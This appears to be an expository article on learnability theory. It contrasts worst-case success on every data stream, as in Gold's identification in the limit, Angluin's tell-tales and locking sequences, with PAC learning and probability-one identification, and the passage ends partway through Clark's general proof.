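# Learnability on typical versus worst-case data streams

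## Data streams, learners and what learnability asks

Learnability theory is the mathematical study of when data can lead a learner to a correct answer. A learner is any rule that reads observations one at a time and guesses an answer after each. The sequence of observations is infinite, so the learner has always seen only a finite beginning of it, which may be logically compatible with several answers. The theory's aim is to identify the questions for which some rule's guesses nevertheless become right. *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) traces the framework to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the cognitive scientist E. Mark Gold, who developed it independently in the 1960s.

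Theorists disagree about which infinite sequences a learner has to cope with. Some sequences are possible but very unusual, such as a fair coin landing heads forever, or a speaker holding back one ordinary English sentence until after a trillion others. Under the *worst-case criterion*, a learner must succeed on every sequence that the background assumptions allow. Under a *typical-stream criterion*, it may fail on some of them, provided the failures form a set that is small in some stated sense. The same class of targets can be unlearnable by one criterion and learnable by the other. The choice of criterion also matters to people who train models on data that are incomplete or have been tampered with.

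### The parts of a learning problem

Schulte gives the standard vocabulary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*. An evidence item is a single observation, such as "this raven is black". A *data stream* $s = (e_1, e_2, \dots)$ is an infinite sequence of evidence items, and $s|n$ is its first $n$ items. A *background assumption* is the set $K$ of data streams consistent with what the inquirer knows, and the streams in $K$ are called *admissible*. The hypotheses are the candidate answers, and each admissible stream has exactly one correct hypothesis, its *target*.

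A *learner* $M$ is a function from finite sequences of evidence to hypotheses, or to "?" when it has no guess yet. It can be a person, a program or a rule that no computer could execute. A learner *converges* to a hypothesis on a stream by time $n$ if it outputs that hypothesis at $n$ and at every later time. It *succeeds* on the stream if it converges to the correct hypothesis, and it solves the problem if it succeeds on every stream in $K$. Requiring success on every stream is the worst-case criterion, which this tradition builds into the meaning of "solve".

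### The easy raven problem

The smallest useful example is the question of whether all ravens are black. In Lin's (2024) *Unified Inductive Logic*, an inquirer observes ravens one by one, writes 1 for a black raven and 0 for a non-black one, and assumes that either all ravens are black or a counterexample would eventually turn up. Lin describes a possible world as a data stream paired with the answer that is true there. The assumption rules out only one world, where the stream is 111… forever but the answer is No because non-black ravens exist but are never observed. (Lin calls the version that includes this world the hard raven problem.) Every stream remains possible, and each now settles the answer, which is Yes on 111… and No on any stream with a 0 in it.

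One learner outputs Yes until it reads a 0, which is a counterexample, and No from then on. On the all-black stream it always outputs Yes, which is correct. On any other stream, the first 0 is at some position $k$, so the learner is wrong for the first $k-1$ steps and right from step $k$ onwards. The learner therefore solves the problem on every stream.

A more cautious learner does worse than the bold rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), in its 2026 revision, compares the bold rule with a sceptical one that never goes beyond what the evidence entails. The sceptic says No after a counterexample and otherwise withholds judgement, so if all ravens are black, it never answers the question. The entry accepts that the next raven could always be white, but objects that a learner who refuses to generalise for that reason is certain to miss one of the two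 possible truths.

The bold learner gets no signal that it has succeeded. On the all-black stream it is correct from the first raven onward, but its evidence never rules out a later white one. Schulte describes this with a phrase from William James, "no bell tolls". The infinite stream represents what the inquirer would see if the inquiry went on, so it doesn't require an inquirer who lives forever.

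### Which quantifier comes first

An obvious wish is to know how many ravens are enough. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, separates two standards that differ only in the order of two phrases. *Uniform convergence* means that there is a number $n$ such that, on every admissible stream, the learner is right from the $n$-th observation on. *Pointwise convergence* means that on every admissible stream there is such an $n$, which may differ from stream to stream:

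$$\text{uniform: } \exists n\ \forall s \in K\ \forall m \ge n:\ M(s|m) \text{ is correct}$$

$$\text{pointwise: } \forall s \in K\ \exists n\ \forall m \ge n:\ M(s|m) \text{ is correct}$$

The bold learner converges pointwise, but no learner converges uniformly in the raven problem. Suppose that some learner were right on every stream from the $n$-th observation on. After $n$ black ravens it must say Yes, since the stream might be all black. But a stream with $n$ black ravens followed by a white one is also admissible. Its first $n$ items are the same, so the learner says Yes there too, although the correct answer is No. The same argument works for every $n$.

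Pointwise convergence puts no limit on what a learner may output in the short run, an objection the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Wesley Salmon pressed against earlier defences of induction. A learner that solves a problem will still solve it if we change only its output on one finite sequence of evidence, whatever the sequence and however silly the new hypothesis.

Lin's answer is to require more than convergence wherever more is achievable. A learner is *stable* if it never abandons a true answer. In the raven problem, convergence and stability together forbid a learner to infer from black ravens alone that some raven is not black. Suppose it says No after $k$ black ravens. To succeed on the all-black stream, it must later switch to Yes, after $m$ black ravens. If raven $m+1$ is white, then No was true all along, so the learner had the true answer at $k$ and abandoned it by $m$, which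 violates stability. A requirement about the long run can therefore constrain the next guess, but only when combined with a second requirement that connects the learner's answers at different stages.

Learnability also requires that *there exists* a single learner that works for every target. This quantifier comes before all the others, so the learner cannot depend on the target. If it could, learning would be trivial, because when the answer is Yes we could choose a learner that always outputs Yes, and likewise for No. Learnability is therefore a property of a whole class of targets, and adding one target to a learnable class can make it unlearnable.

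### Texts and identification in the limit

In Gold's version, the learner must identify which language, from a known class, its data come from. A language here is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The abstract of his 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes two ways of supplying the data. A *text* lists only strings from the language, in any order and with repetitions allowed, and includes each one at least once. An *informant* presents strings and labels each as inside or outside the language, so it gives the learner negative examples, which a text never does.

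A learner *identifies* a class of languages *in the limit* if, for every language in the class and every text for it, the guesses settle after finitely many steps on one correct description:

$$\exists M\ \forall L\ \forall\, t \text{ a text for } L\ \exists n\ \forall m \ge n:\ M(t|m) = \text{one fixed, correct description of } L$$

The class of all finite languages shows how this can work. The learner can always guess that the language consists of exactly the strings it has seen so far. Because the language is finite, all its strings have appeared by some point in the text, and from then on the guess is correct and never changes. The learner cannot tell when it has reached this point, because a new string could still appear after any run of repetitions, however long. Gold proved that some other classes have no learner that meets the requirement.

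The definition of a text assumes that every string of the language eventually appears, just as the easy raven problem assumes that any non-black raven eventually turns up. It also assumes that no string from outside the language appears. Gold's learner depends on both assumptions, and data that people gather in practice can violate either.

### PAC learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, made a different bargain. He let chance supply the data, and he asked for an answer within a feasible number of steps. His framework now goes by the name *probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the modern definition. There is a set $X$ of possible instances, say pictures, and a target $f$ that labels each instance 1 or 0, say dog or not dog. The target comes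 from a class $C$ that the learner knows. Instances arrive independently from a probability distribution $D$ over $X$, which the learner does not know, and each carries its correct label. From a finite sample the learner produces a hypothesis $h$, whose error is the chance that it mislabels a fresh instance from the same distribution:

$$\text{error}_D(h,f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \ne f(x)]$$

A PAC learner for $C$ takes two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, both between 0 and 1. For every target in $C$ and every distribution $D$, it must produce with probability at least $1-\delta$ a hypothesis whose error is at most $\varepsilon$. The number of examples it may use depends on $\varepsilon$, on $\delta$ and on the size of the instances. (Valiant's original definition was slightly different: its examples were all positive, the learner could put questions to an oracle, and one parameter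 did the work of both tolerances.)

The error allowance $\varepsilon$ covers cases so rare that a learner is unlikely to encounter them. The confidence allowance $\delta$ covers the chance that a random sample is badly unrepresentative, which Servedio points out no learner can rule out.

PAC learning is therefore a hybrid of worst-case and typical-case requirements. A PAC learner must succeed for every target and every distribution $D$, but it may fail on unlucky samples from $D$, provided they are improbable. This allows the sample size to be fixed in advance, which was not possible in the raven problem. Suppose that ravens arrive as independent draws and that each has a probability above 1% of not being black. Then the probability of seeing 459 black ravens in a row is below 1%, because $0.99^{459} < 0.01$. Whatever the distribution, 459 black ravens in a row are enough to conclude that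 non-black ravens are probably rare, but no sample size settles whether there are any, as in the original problem.

Valiant's illustration is an urn that holds marbles of $S$ kinds in unknown proportions. As long as the kinds not yet seen make up at least 1 per cent of the urn, each draw has at least a 1 per cent chance of revealing a new kind, which can happen at most $S$ times. With ten kinds, his bound is about 2,900 draws for a better than 99 per cent chance that the unseen kinds make up less than 1 per cent of the urn.

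Drawing examples at random also prevents a teacher from giving too much help. Valiant worried that a teacher free to choose the sequence could encode the answer in the order and repetition of the examples. Since the same $D$ supplies both the sample and the test, the guarantee holds only in the environment where the learning took place. Servedio's example is an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest.

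### Excluding a stream and forgiving failure on it

A theorist can be lenient with a learner in two different ways, which are easily confused in discussions of "typical" data. The theorist can *exclude* a troublesome case by adopting a background assumption under which it does not arise, or keep the case and *forgive* the learner for failing there.

The easy raven problem assumes away the world in which white ravens stay hidden forever, and the bold learner succeeds in every world that remains. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* notes more generally that enough background knowledge makes an unsolvable problem solvable, and that in many sciences the pivotal assumptions are those that make reliable inquiry feasible. The guarantee of success holds only as far as the assumption does. If there are hidden white ravens after all, the theorem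 is still true but has no use.

In classical statistics, a learner can succeed without being right on every data stream. Lin's example is a learner that must decide whether a coin is fair, assuming that the coin's bias is constant and its tosses are independent. A fair coin could land heads forever, producing the same stream as a coin that always lands heads, so no learner can be right in both cases. Statisticians accept that the learner will be wrong on some runs and require only that it be right with high probability, whatever the bias.

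Excluding streams and forgiving failures both end with success on all streams outside some set $N$. A theorist who excludes streams must specify $N$ before considering any learner and defend the claim that those streams do not occur. Forgiving failures is a weaker demand because it limits only the size of $N$, and which streams $N$ contains may depend on the learner. In the raven problem, a learner that always answers No without looking at any birds fails on exactly one stream out of uncountably many. If one stream is always a negligible loss, this learner passes, but it should not, because it fails on the only stream on which Yes is true. PAC learning prevents this by applying its requirement to every distribution, including one on which all ravens are black. Any criterion that allows failure on a small set of streams needs a safeguard of this kind.

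Theorists disagree about how lenient the standard for learning should be. Lin's principle is to strive for the highest standard that the problem allows, which is a guarantee of the exact truth if possible, otherwise a high chance of the exact truth, and otherwise a high chance of coming close. Lin acknowledges that this leaves open how standards should be ranked, and theorists have taken five approaches. Gold's tradition takes the worst case and requires success on every admissible stream. A probabilistic school draws the stream at random and requires identification with probability one. A topological school uses no probabilities and allows failure on a set of streams that is negligible in a sense based on the geometry of the space of streams. Work on language generation still requires success on every stream but sets an easier task, in which the learner must eventually produce only new,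 correct strings and never has to identify the language. Research on smoothed adversaries has an adversary choose data to make the learner fail, but the adversary must draw each example from a distribution that is not too concentrated.

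## The case for success on every stream

Gold's tradition sets a stricter standard for learners than the other four approaches do, because its defenders want a guarantee that requires no theory of where the data come from. Anyone who claims that a method works with high probability must supply the probabilities. But nobody knows them at the start of an inquiry, and any account of how the data arise is another hypothesis that needs evidence. A guarantee for every admissible stream requires only a list of the possibilities the inquirer takes seriously.

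The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held an early version of this view. He thought induction deserves trust because an inquirer who persists long enough will correct its errors. Putnam brought mathematics to the subject in a 1963 critique of Carnap, who hoped for a formula for how strongly any given evidence supports a prediction. In a simplified form of Putnam's argument, the data are 0s and 1s and a computer can evaluate the formula. Before each item, a supplier works out which digit the formula favours and delivers the other one. The formula is therefore wrong about every item, even though the stream follows an exact rule and some other learner could predict it perfectly.

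Putnam's supplier reacts to the learner, and some real suppliers do too. A spammer rewrites a message when a filter blocks it, and parents simplify their speech for a small child. A model that draws data from a fixed distribution regardless of what the learner does leaves out such cases. A learner that succeeds on every admissible stream also succeeds on any admissible stream these reactions produce.

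Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour, philosophers who developed the theory after Putnam, call the standard *logical reliability*, and Schulte calls the approach *means-ends epistemology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this approach to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" for a date $t$ if it is green and examined before $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. A run of green emeralds fits "all emeralds are green" and also "all emeralds are grue" for any date still to come. Suppose these are the only possibilities. One rule guesses that all emeralds are green until a blue one turns up, then guesses grue for that date, and ends up right on every stream. Another rule always guesses that the next emerald will be the first blue one, and it is wrong forever if all emeralds are green.

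The worst-case criterion therefore favours the first rule even if we don't assume that "grue" is an unnatural word. People who had grown up speaking of grue things would reach the same conclusion. But the conclusion depends on the background assumptions, since Schulte and others have shown that a different set of possibilities can reverse it.

A learner can also be guaranteed to succeed when no finite amount of data could refute either hypothesis. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, either all but finitely many ravens are black or all but finitely many are white. Seeing a hundred white ravens doesn't settle the question, because they might all be exceptions. The learner keeps its current guess until more than 70% of the ravens seen have the other colour, and then it switches. Since there are only finitely many exceptions, the share of the majority colour eventually passes 70% and stays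 there. The argument doesn't use probabilities, and it holds whatever order the exceptions come in.

### Gold's proof on one class

Gold's 1967 theorem limits what such guarantees can cover. For each positive integer $n$, let $L_n = \{1, 2, \dots, n\}$, and consider the class that contains every $L_n$ and the set $\mathbb{N}$ of all positive integers. The numbers stand for strings.

Without $\mathbb{N}$, the class is as easy to learn as the class of all finite languages. The learner guesses $L_m$, where $m$ is the largest number it has read. But on a text for $\mathbb{N}$, this learner raises its guess forever. By Gold's argument, any learner that succeeds on $\mathbb{N}$ fails on at least one of the finite sets.

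Against any learner $M$, an adversary can choose a stream that repeats 1 until $M$ guesses $L_1$, then repeats 2 until $M$ guesses $L_2$, then moves on to 3, and so on.

- At some stage $n$, the guess $L_n$ never comes. The adversary goes on repeating $n$ forever. The stream contains the numbers from 1 to $n$ and no others, so it is a text for $L_n$, and $M$ has failed to settle on $L_n$.
- Every stage ends. Then every positive integer appears, and the stream is a text for $\mathbb{N}$. But $M$ has guessed $L_1$, then $L_2$, then $L_3$, and so on without end, so it never settles on anything.

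In both cases $M$ fails on a text for some member of the class. Since $M$ could be any learner, no learner identifies the class in the limit. The adversary eventually presents every true item and never presents a false one. It can defeat every learner because, at every finite stage, the data fit $\mathbb{N}$ and infinitely many of the finite sets equally well.

A learner cannot succeed on every stream by treating the absence of new numbers as evidence that the set is finite. Suppose it guesses $\mathbb{N}$ while new record numbers keep arriving, and switches to $L_m$ once 1,000 items in a row have contained nothing above $m$. This learner identifies every finite set in the class, and it also identifies $\mathbb{N}$ on the stream 1, 2, 3, … But it fails when the adversary repeats each number until the learner switches, because its guesses then run $\mathbb{N}$, $L_1$, $\mathbb{N}$, $L_2$,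 $\mathbb{N}$, $L_3$ and so on forever. A learner that waits for a million items, or for a period that lengthens as the data come in, fails in the same way on a slower stream.

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed that children get around Gold's theorem in this way. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that a child predicts what adults will say and treats each failed prediction as a sign that a rule is wrong. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, replies that the theorem covers every learner, including those with biases, limited memories and habits of prediction. Such habits may help a learner on many streams, but they cannot guarantee success on all of them.

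Johnson also points out that the adversary doesn't need to know how the learner works. The proof shows that a bad stream exists, and the adversary who waits for a guess is only a way of describing that stream. Someone who knew nothing about the learner could supply the same stream by accident.

### Which classes the theorem covers

Johnson proves the result for any class that contains an endless chain of languages, each with all the strings of the one before and some more, together with the language that collects all their strings:

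$$L_1 \subsetneq L_2 \subsetneq L_3 \subsetneq \cdots, \qquad L_\infty = L_1 \cup L_2 \cup L_3 \cup \cdots$$

The proof is the same as the one above, with new strings in place of new numbers. Gold's own version, Theorem I.8 in his paper, is that no learner can identify from text a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. This follows from the chain version. If $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ are the strings of the infinite language, then the finite languages $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ and so on form the chain, and their union is the infinite language.

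Adding languages to an unlearnable class cannot make it learnable. The regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. They include every finite language and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify the whole class from text. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant makes even the much larger class of context-sensitive languages learnable. The sets of numbers above show why negative examples help. With an informant, the learner guesses $\mathbb{N}$ until it reads that some number lies outside the target, and then guesses $L_m$ for the largest number $m$ that it has seen labelled as inside.

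The difficulty lies in how the languages overlap, though several writers have placed it elsewhere. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon took Gold to have shown that the layered structure of grammar makes its rules undiscoverable, but the sets $L_n$ have almost no structure. Johnson notes that an infinite class is trivially learnable if no two of its languages share a sentence, however complicated each one is. The psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff objected that Gold's learner hears bare strings, without tone of voice or social setting. Johnson answers that a "string" can include a description of all this, and the proof still works for any class of enriched languages that contains a chain like the $L_n$ and its union.

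### Tell-tales

The special danger in learning from text is guessing too large a language. If the guess is too small, some later string will contradict it. If the guess contains the whole target and more besides, nothing in the text ever will. Angluin, a computer scientist, found in 1980 the condition under which a learner can avoid this danger. A *tell-tale* for a language $L$ in a class $C$ is a finite part of $L$ that no smaller language in the class contains:

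$$T \subseteq L,\quad T \text{ finite},\quad \text{and no } L' \in C \text{ satisfies } T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L$$

Some learner can identify a class of languages from text exactly when every language in the class has a tell-tale. This is Angluin's theorem, which Johnson states for languages whose strings a program can list. The learner here may be any function, computable or not.

In the class above, $\{n\}$ is a tell-tale for $L_n$, because every smaller set in the class stops before $n$. The set $\mathbb{N}$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of positive integers has a largest member $m$, and $L_m$ contains the whole finite set but is still smaller than $\mathbb{N}$. Removing all but finitely many of the finite sets from the class would give $\mathbb{N}$ a tell-tale. For example, if $L_{100}$ were the largest finite set in the class, $\{101\}$ would be a tell-tale for $\mathbb{N}$.

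To use tell-tales, a learner lists the languages of the class as $L_1, L_2, \dots$ with tell-tales $T_1, T_2, \dots$ At each moment, $L_i$ is a candidate if the data so far include all of $T_i$ and nothing outside $L_i$, and the learner guesses the first candidate on the list. Suppose that the target first appears on the list as $L_k$. All of $T_k$ eventually appears in the data, and nothing outside $L_k$ ever does, so $L_k$ is a candidate from some time on. If an earlier language $L_j$ lacks some string of the target, that string eventually appears and rules $L_j$ out for good. If $L_j$ instead contains the target and more, then $T_j$ must include a string from outside the target, because otherwise the target would be a smaller language that contains $T_j$. That string never appears, so $L_j$ never becomes a candidate. The learner therefore settles on $L_k$.

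Cautious guessing of this kind works for one problem in particle physics. Physicists can observe that a reaction occurs but never that one is impossible, so their data resemble a text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method of Schulte's that adopts conservation laws that permit every observed reaction and rule out as many others as possible. The method is certain to settle on laws that fit all the observations. On the known data, its laws permit the same reactions as the Standard Model's conservation of charge, baryon number and the lepton numbers. With a fixed list of particles, finitely many reactions entail the possibility of all the others that the laws permit, so those reactions serve as a tell-tale.

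### Locking sequences

Tell-tales are also necessary, because of a fact that the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum proved about successful learners. If $M$ identifies $L$, then there is some finite sequence $\sigma$ of strings from $L$ after which $M$ guesses $L$ and no further strings from $L$ can change its guess. Such a sequence is a *locking sequence* for $M$ on $L$:

$$M(\sigma) \text{ describes } L, \quad\text{and}\quad M(\sigma\tau) = M(\sigma) \text{ for every finite sequence } \tau \text{ of strings from } L$$

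This is more than the definition of identification requires. The definition seems to allow that, after any finite beginning, some other truthful continuation could have made the learner change its guess.

The Blums' proof uses another adversary to show that if $M$ identifies $L$, it must have a locking sequence on $L$. Suppose it has none. Then whenever $M$ correctly guesses $L$, some further strings from $L$ would change its guess. The adversary presents the strings of $L$ one by one, and each time $M$'s guess is correct, the adversary inserts strings that change it. The result is still a text for $L$. At the end of every round, $M$ either has a wrong guess or has just changed its guess, so it never settles on a correct one and doesn't identify $L$.

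The strings in a locking sequence $\sigma$ for $L$ form a tell-tale for $L$. Suppose that some language $L'$ in the class contained all of them and was a proper subset of $L$. The adversary could present $\sigma$ followed by a text for $L'$. The whole stream would be a text for $L'$, but every item would also belong to $L$, so $M$ would keep $L$ as its hypothesis forever. A learner that identifies both $L$ and $L'$ cannot do this, so no such $L'$ exists.

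Once the learner has seen the locking sequence $\sigma$, further strings from $L$ cannot change its guess, whatever order they come in. A string from outside $L$ may still change it. Some learners settle on a particular text without ever passing through a locking sequence, but the computer scientist Mark Fulk showed how to replace any learner with one that always passes through a locking sequence on texts for the languages it identifies. The new learner identifies every language the old one did.

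A learner that is a computer program must be able to find the tell-tales, so it is not enough that these finite sets exist. Angluin's condition for computable learners applies to a numbered list of languages where a program can decide which strings belong to which language. It requires a second program that, given the number of a language, prints the strings of a tell-tale for that language one by one. This program need not indicate when it has printed the last string, because the learner can use the strings printed so far and correct itself later.

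A harder class shows that tell-tales can exist out of a program's reach. Let $K$ be the set of numbers of computer programs that eventually halt, and let the class contain $K$ and every set formed by adding one number to $K$. Each set has a tell-tale: the empty set for $K$, because the class contains no smaller set, and $\{x\}$ for $K$ with an extra number $x$. A learner with unlimited powers guesses $K$ until it reads a number outside $K$, then adds that number to its guess.

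No computer program can identify this class, even though the data contain enough information to identify the target. Suppose that $M$ did, and let $\sigma$ be a locking sequence for $M$ on $K$. For any program number $x$, give $M$ the items of $\sigma$, then $x$, then the members of $K$. A computer can list those members by running all programs side by side and noting each one as it halts. If program $x$ halts, every item belongs to $K$ and $M$ never changes its guess. If program $x$ runs forever, the target is $K$ with $x$ added, and $M$ must change its guess. A change of guess would therefore reveal every program that never halts, which contradicts Alan Turing's theorem that no program can decide whether programs halt.

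### When a program supplies the data

Gold also considered restricting which texts the supplier may present. A text is *computable* if some program, given $n$, returns its $n$-th item. It is *primitive recursive* if some such program fixes the number of rounds of each loop before the loop begins, which ensures that the program always finishes. Most functions of everyday arithmetic are primitive recursive.

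The limits on learning almost disappear when the texts are primitive recursive. Johnson reports Gold's finding that a single learner can then identify every *recursively enumerable* language, meaning every language whose strings some program can list. This class includes all finite languages and many infinite ones. The learner must state each guess as a program that generates the language's strings, but it need not supply a program that tests whether a given string belongs.

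The learner uses *identification by enumeration*, which the textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* describes as always guessing the first hypothesis on a fixed list that is consistent with the data. Here the list consists of programs for primitive recursive texts, $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ A computer can write out this list because the form of a program shows whether its loops have limits. After each item, the learner finds the first program on the list that reproduces the stream so far and guesses the language that this program prints. Some program $p_k$ generates the actual stream. Each earlier program either generates it too or differs from it at some position, and the learner drops the program when the stream reaches that position. Only $k-1$ programs come before $p_k$, so the learner eventually settles on a program that generates the stream. This program prints every string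 in the target language and no others.

This learner succeeds by identifying the supplier's program, and it gets the language as a by-product. On the stream 1, 1, 1, … it settles on a program that prints 1 forever, which generates $L_1$. On 1, 2, 3, … it settles on a program that prints $\mathbb{N}$. This success depends on letting the learner guess generating programs. If its guesses must be testing programs, then by Gold's Theorem I.9 a class of all finite languages and one infinite language is unlearnable even from primitive recursive texts. A generating program that has run for years without printing a given string may still print it later.

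If a program can identify a class from every computable text, some program can identify that class from every text. Allowing only computable texts therefore doesn't change which classes programs can identify. The restriction would still seem more natural, since people may well believe that a computer could simulate parents, instruments and natural processes.

Enumeration fails here because no computer can list programs for all computable texts without including some that never finish. A learner that tests one of those would wait forever for the next item. The adversary is also as powerful as before. In the proof for $L_1, L_2, \dots$ and $\mathbb{N}$, it only has to run $M$, read the guess and choose the next number. If $M$ is a program and each set has one name, a program can do all this, so the stream on which $M$ fails is computable.

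The general proof uses the search for strings that change the learner's guess, which a computer can carry out when $M$ is a program and $L$ is recursively enumerable. If the search always succeeded, it would produce a computable text on which $M$ never settles. So if $M$ succeeds on all computable texts, there must be some finite sequence after which no strings from $L$ change its guess. A second program can look for such a sequence while it reads an arbitrary text, and adopt $M$'s guess after that sequence.

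The same restriction, to computable texts, lets a single non-computable learner identify every recursively enumerable language. The learner can tell which programs return an item at every position tested so far, so it enumerates all programs and picks the first that fits. The opposite restriction, to texts that no program generates, helps neither kind of learner, as the computer scientist Rolf Wiehagen showed for one of the two cases.

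The table lists these results for learners that guess generating programs. The entry for computable learners on all texts applies to Angluin's setting, a numbered list of languages with decidable membership.

| Texts allowed | Learner is a program | Learner may be non-computable |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | Classes whose tell-tales a program can find | Classes in which every language has a tell-tale |
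| All computable texts | No more than from all texts | All recursively enumerable languages at once |
| Primitive recursive texts | All recursively enumerable languages at once | All recursively enumerable languages at once |

These results show that the mild assumption that some program generates the data is not enough to help a computable learner. The learner gains when it can search a list of programs that is sure to include the supplier's. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of the primitive recursive case, and it is hard to see how an inquirer would know that a natural source obeys such a limit.

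### Whether real learners meet such streams

Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as support for the view that children are born with specific knowledge about language. They argued that children learn their language without being told which sentences are wrong, so something innate must narrow the range of languages they consider. Johnson objects that this confuses two senses of "learnable". Gold's sense requires a learner to succeed on every text, with no limit on how long it takes. A psychologist wants to know whether almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, acquires the language or something very similar between the ages of one and five.

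Neither sense implies the other. The psychologist's sense includes a deadline, and J. L. Morgan estimated that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. As with the ravens, no learner could meet such a deadline on every text, even with only two candidate languages that share some sentences. But the psychologist's sense also excludes strange environments and requires only an approximate answer, which makes success easier.

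Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth. Calculator makers ignore this limit because the truths a calculator can't compute never come up in ordinary use. Johnson thinks children may likewise never hear the texts that make every learner of a class fail.

The comparison is persuasive about the argument for innate knowledge, which needs a premise about real environments. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the adversary's streams, because Johnson doesn't say which environments are normal. The adversary in Gold's proof repeats an item until the learner has mastered it and then introduces the next one, much as a careful teacher does. The learner fails because the stream continues this way forever, with pauses that match the learner's habits, and "normal" is too vague to show how much of that it excludes.

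Defenders of the worst-case criterion can agree that some texts never occur, but they reply that anyone who excludes texts should state the exclusion as a background assumption. In the class of the sets $L_n$ and $\mathbb{N}$, one might assume that a text for $\mathbb{N}$ contains a new record number at least once in every 1,000 items. The patient learner then succeeds on every text that remains. Someone who knows the supplier can judge whether 1,000 is reasonable, and can see that if it is wrong, the learner will mistake a long pause between records for the end of the list and guess a finite set. Statisticians usually state a different restriction, that the items are drawn at random, regardless of what the learner has guessed.

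## The case for success with probability one

Suppose that each item in the stream is drawn at random from the target language, regardless of what the learner has guessed. A misleading run can still occur by chance, but long ones are rare, and a learner that can calculate how rare they are can wait until chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. Gold's adversarial streams are then possible but have probability zero, like a fair coin landing heads forever. The learner has to succeed with probability one, so failures on such streams don't count against it.

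Horning (1969) took this approach in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, using stochastic grammars, which attach a probability to each rule and so determine how often each sentence occurs as well as which sentences are possible. For example, a noun phrase might expand into an article and a noun 70% of the time and into a name 30% of the time. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, notes that people usually cite Horning for the learnability of stochastic context-free grammars, in which each rule rewrites one symbol regardless of its neighbours. Clark thinks this understates the result, because the same method works for any class of decidable languages that a program can list, provided each language comes with a suitable probability distribution. His version of the proof follows a 1986 textbook by Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein.

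### Measure-one identification

Each language $L$ in the class $C$ comes with a distribution $P_L$ that gives every string of $L$ a positive probability and every other string probability zero. The stream consists of independent draws from $P_L$, so the probability of any finite beginning is the product of the probabilities of its items. These products determine the probability of sets of infinite streams. A learner $M$ achieves *measure-one identification* of the class if

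$$\text{for every } L \in C:\quad \Pr_{t \sim P_L^{\infty}}\big[\,M \text{ identifies } L \text{ on } t\,\big] = 1$$

The definition no longer has to require that the stream be a text. A string with probability $p > 0$ is missing from the first $m$ draws with probability $(1-p)^m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. Since there are only countably many strings, with probability one every such string eventually appears. The learner must still succeed for every language in the class, so it cannot pass by always guessing the same one.

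Proofs in this area depend on the Borel-Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of a sequence of events $E_1, E_2, \dots$ have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum is the expected number of events that happen, and a count with a finite expectation has zero probability of being infinite.

Clark illustrates the lemma with unfair coins. If the $n$-th coin lands heads with probability $2^{-n}$, the probabilities sum to 1, so there will almost surely be only finitely many heads. If it lands heads with probability $1/n$, the sum is infinite, and by a companion lemma for independent events, there will almost surely be infinitely many heads. A learner whose chance of error shrinks to zero may therefore never stop making mistakes, unless the chance shrinks fast enough for the sum to be finite.

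### A rule for the initial segments

The class that defeated every learner in Gold's proof, with the sets $L_n = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and the set $\mathbb{N}$ of all positive integers, becomes easy once the learner knows the probabilities. Suppose that under $\mathbb{N}$ the number $i$ has probability $2^{-i}$, and that under $L_n$ the same weights apply, rescaled to sum to 1. The largest of $m$ draws from $\mathbb{N}$ is then usually close to $\log_2 m$, while the largest draw from $L_n$ can never exceed $n$. A learner can put a threshold between the two:

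$$\text{guess } \mathbb{N} \text{ if the largest number seen is at least } \tfrac12 \log_2 m; \text{ otherwise guess the segment up to that number}$$

Suppose first that the target is $\mathbb{N}$. After 1,024 draws the threshold is 5. A single draw is 5 or more with probability 1/16, so the chance that no draw reaches the threshold, and that the learner wrongly rejects $\mathbb{N}$, is $(15/16)^{1024}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-29}$. For any $m$, a draw reaches the threshold with probability at least $1/\sqrt m$, which gives

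$$\Pr[\text{reject } \mathbb{N} \text{ after } m \text{ draws}] \;\le\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)^m \;\le\; e^{-\sqrt m}$$

These bounds sum to less than 2 over all $m$. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the learner almost surely rejects $\mathbb{N}$ only finitely many times, so from some point on it always guesses $\mathbb{N}$.

If the target is $\{1,2,3,4\}$, the guess is right once the number 4 has appeared and $m$ exceeds 256, because the threshold is then above 4. Under this target the number 4 has probability 1/15, so the chance that it is still missing after 257 draws is about 1 in 50 million. Larger segments take much longer, because the rule can't output $L_n$ until more than $4^n$ items have appeared, which for $L_{20}$ is over a trillion.

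The set $\mathbb{N}$ still has no tell-tale, but the learner can treat the absence of larger numbers as evidence against $\mathbb{N}$, because if $\mathbb{N}$ were the target, one would almost certainly have appeared by now. The patient learner that waited for 1,000 items without a new record reasoned in the same way, but it had no justification for choosing 1,000, whereas here the learner can use the distribution to determine how long to wait.

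### The general proof

Clark's proof computes a waiting time for every language on the list $L_1, L_2, \dots$. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be all the possible strings. A sample *agrees* with $L$ through $n$ if, among $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it contains exactly the strings that belong to $L$.

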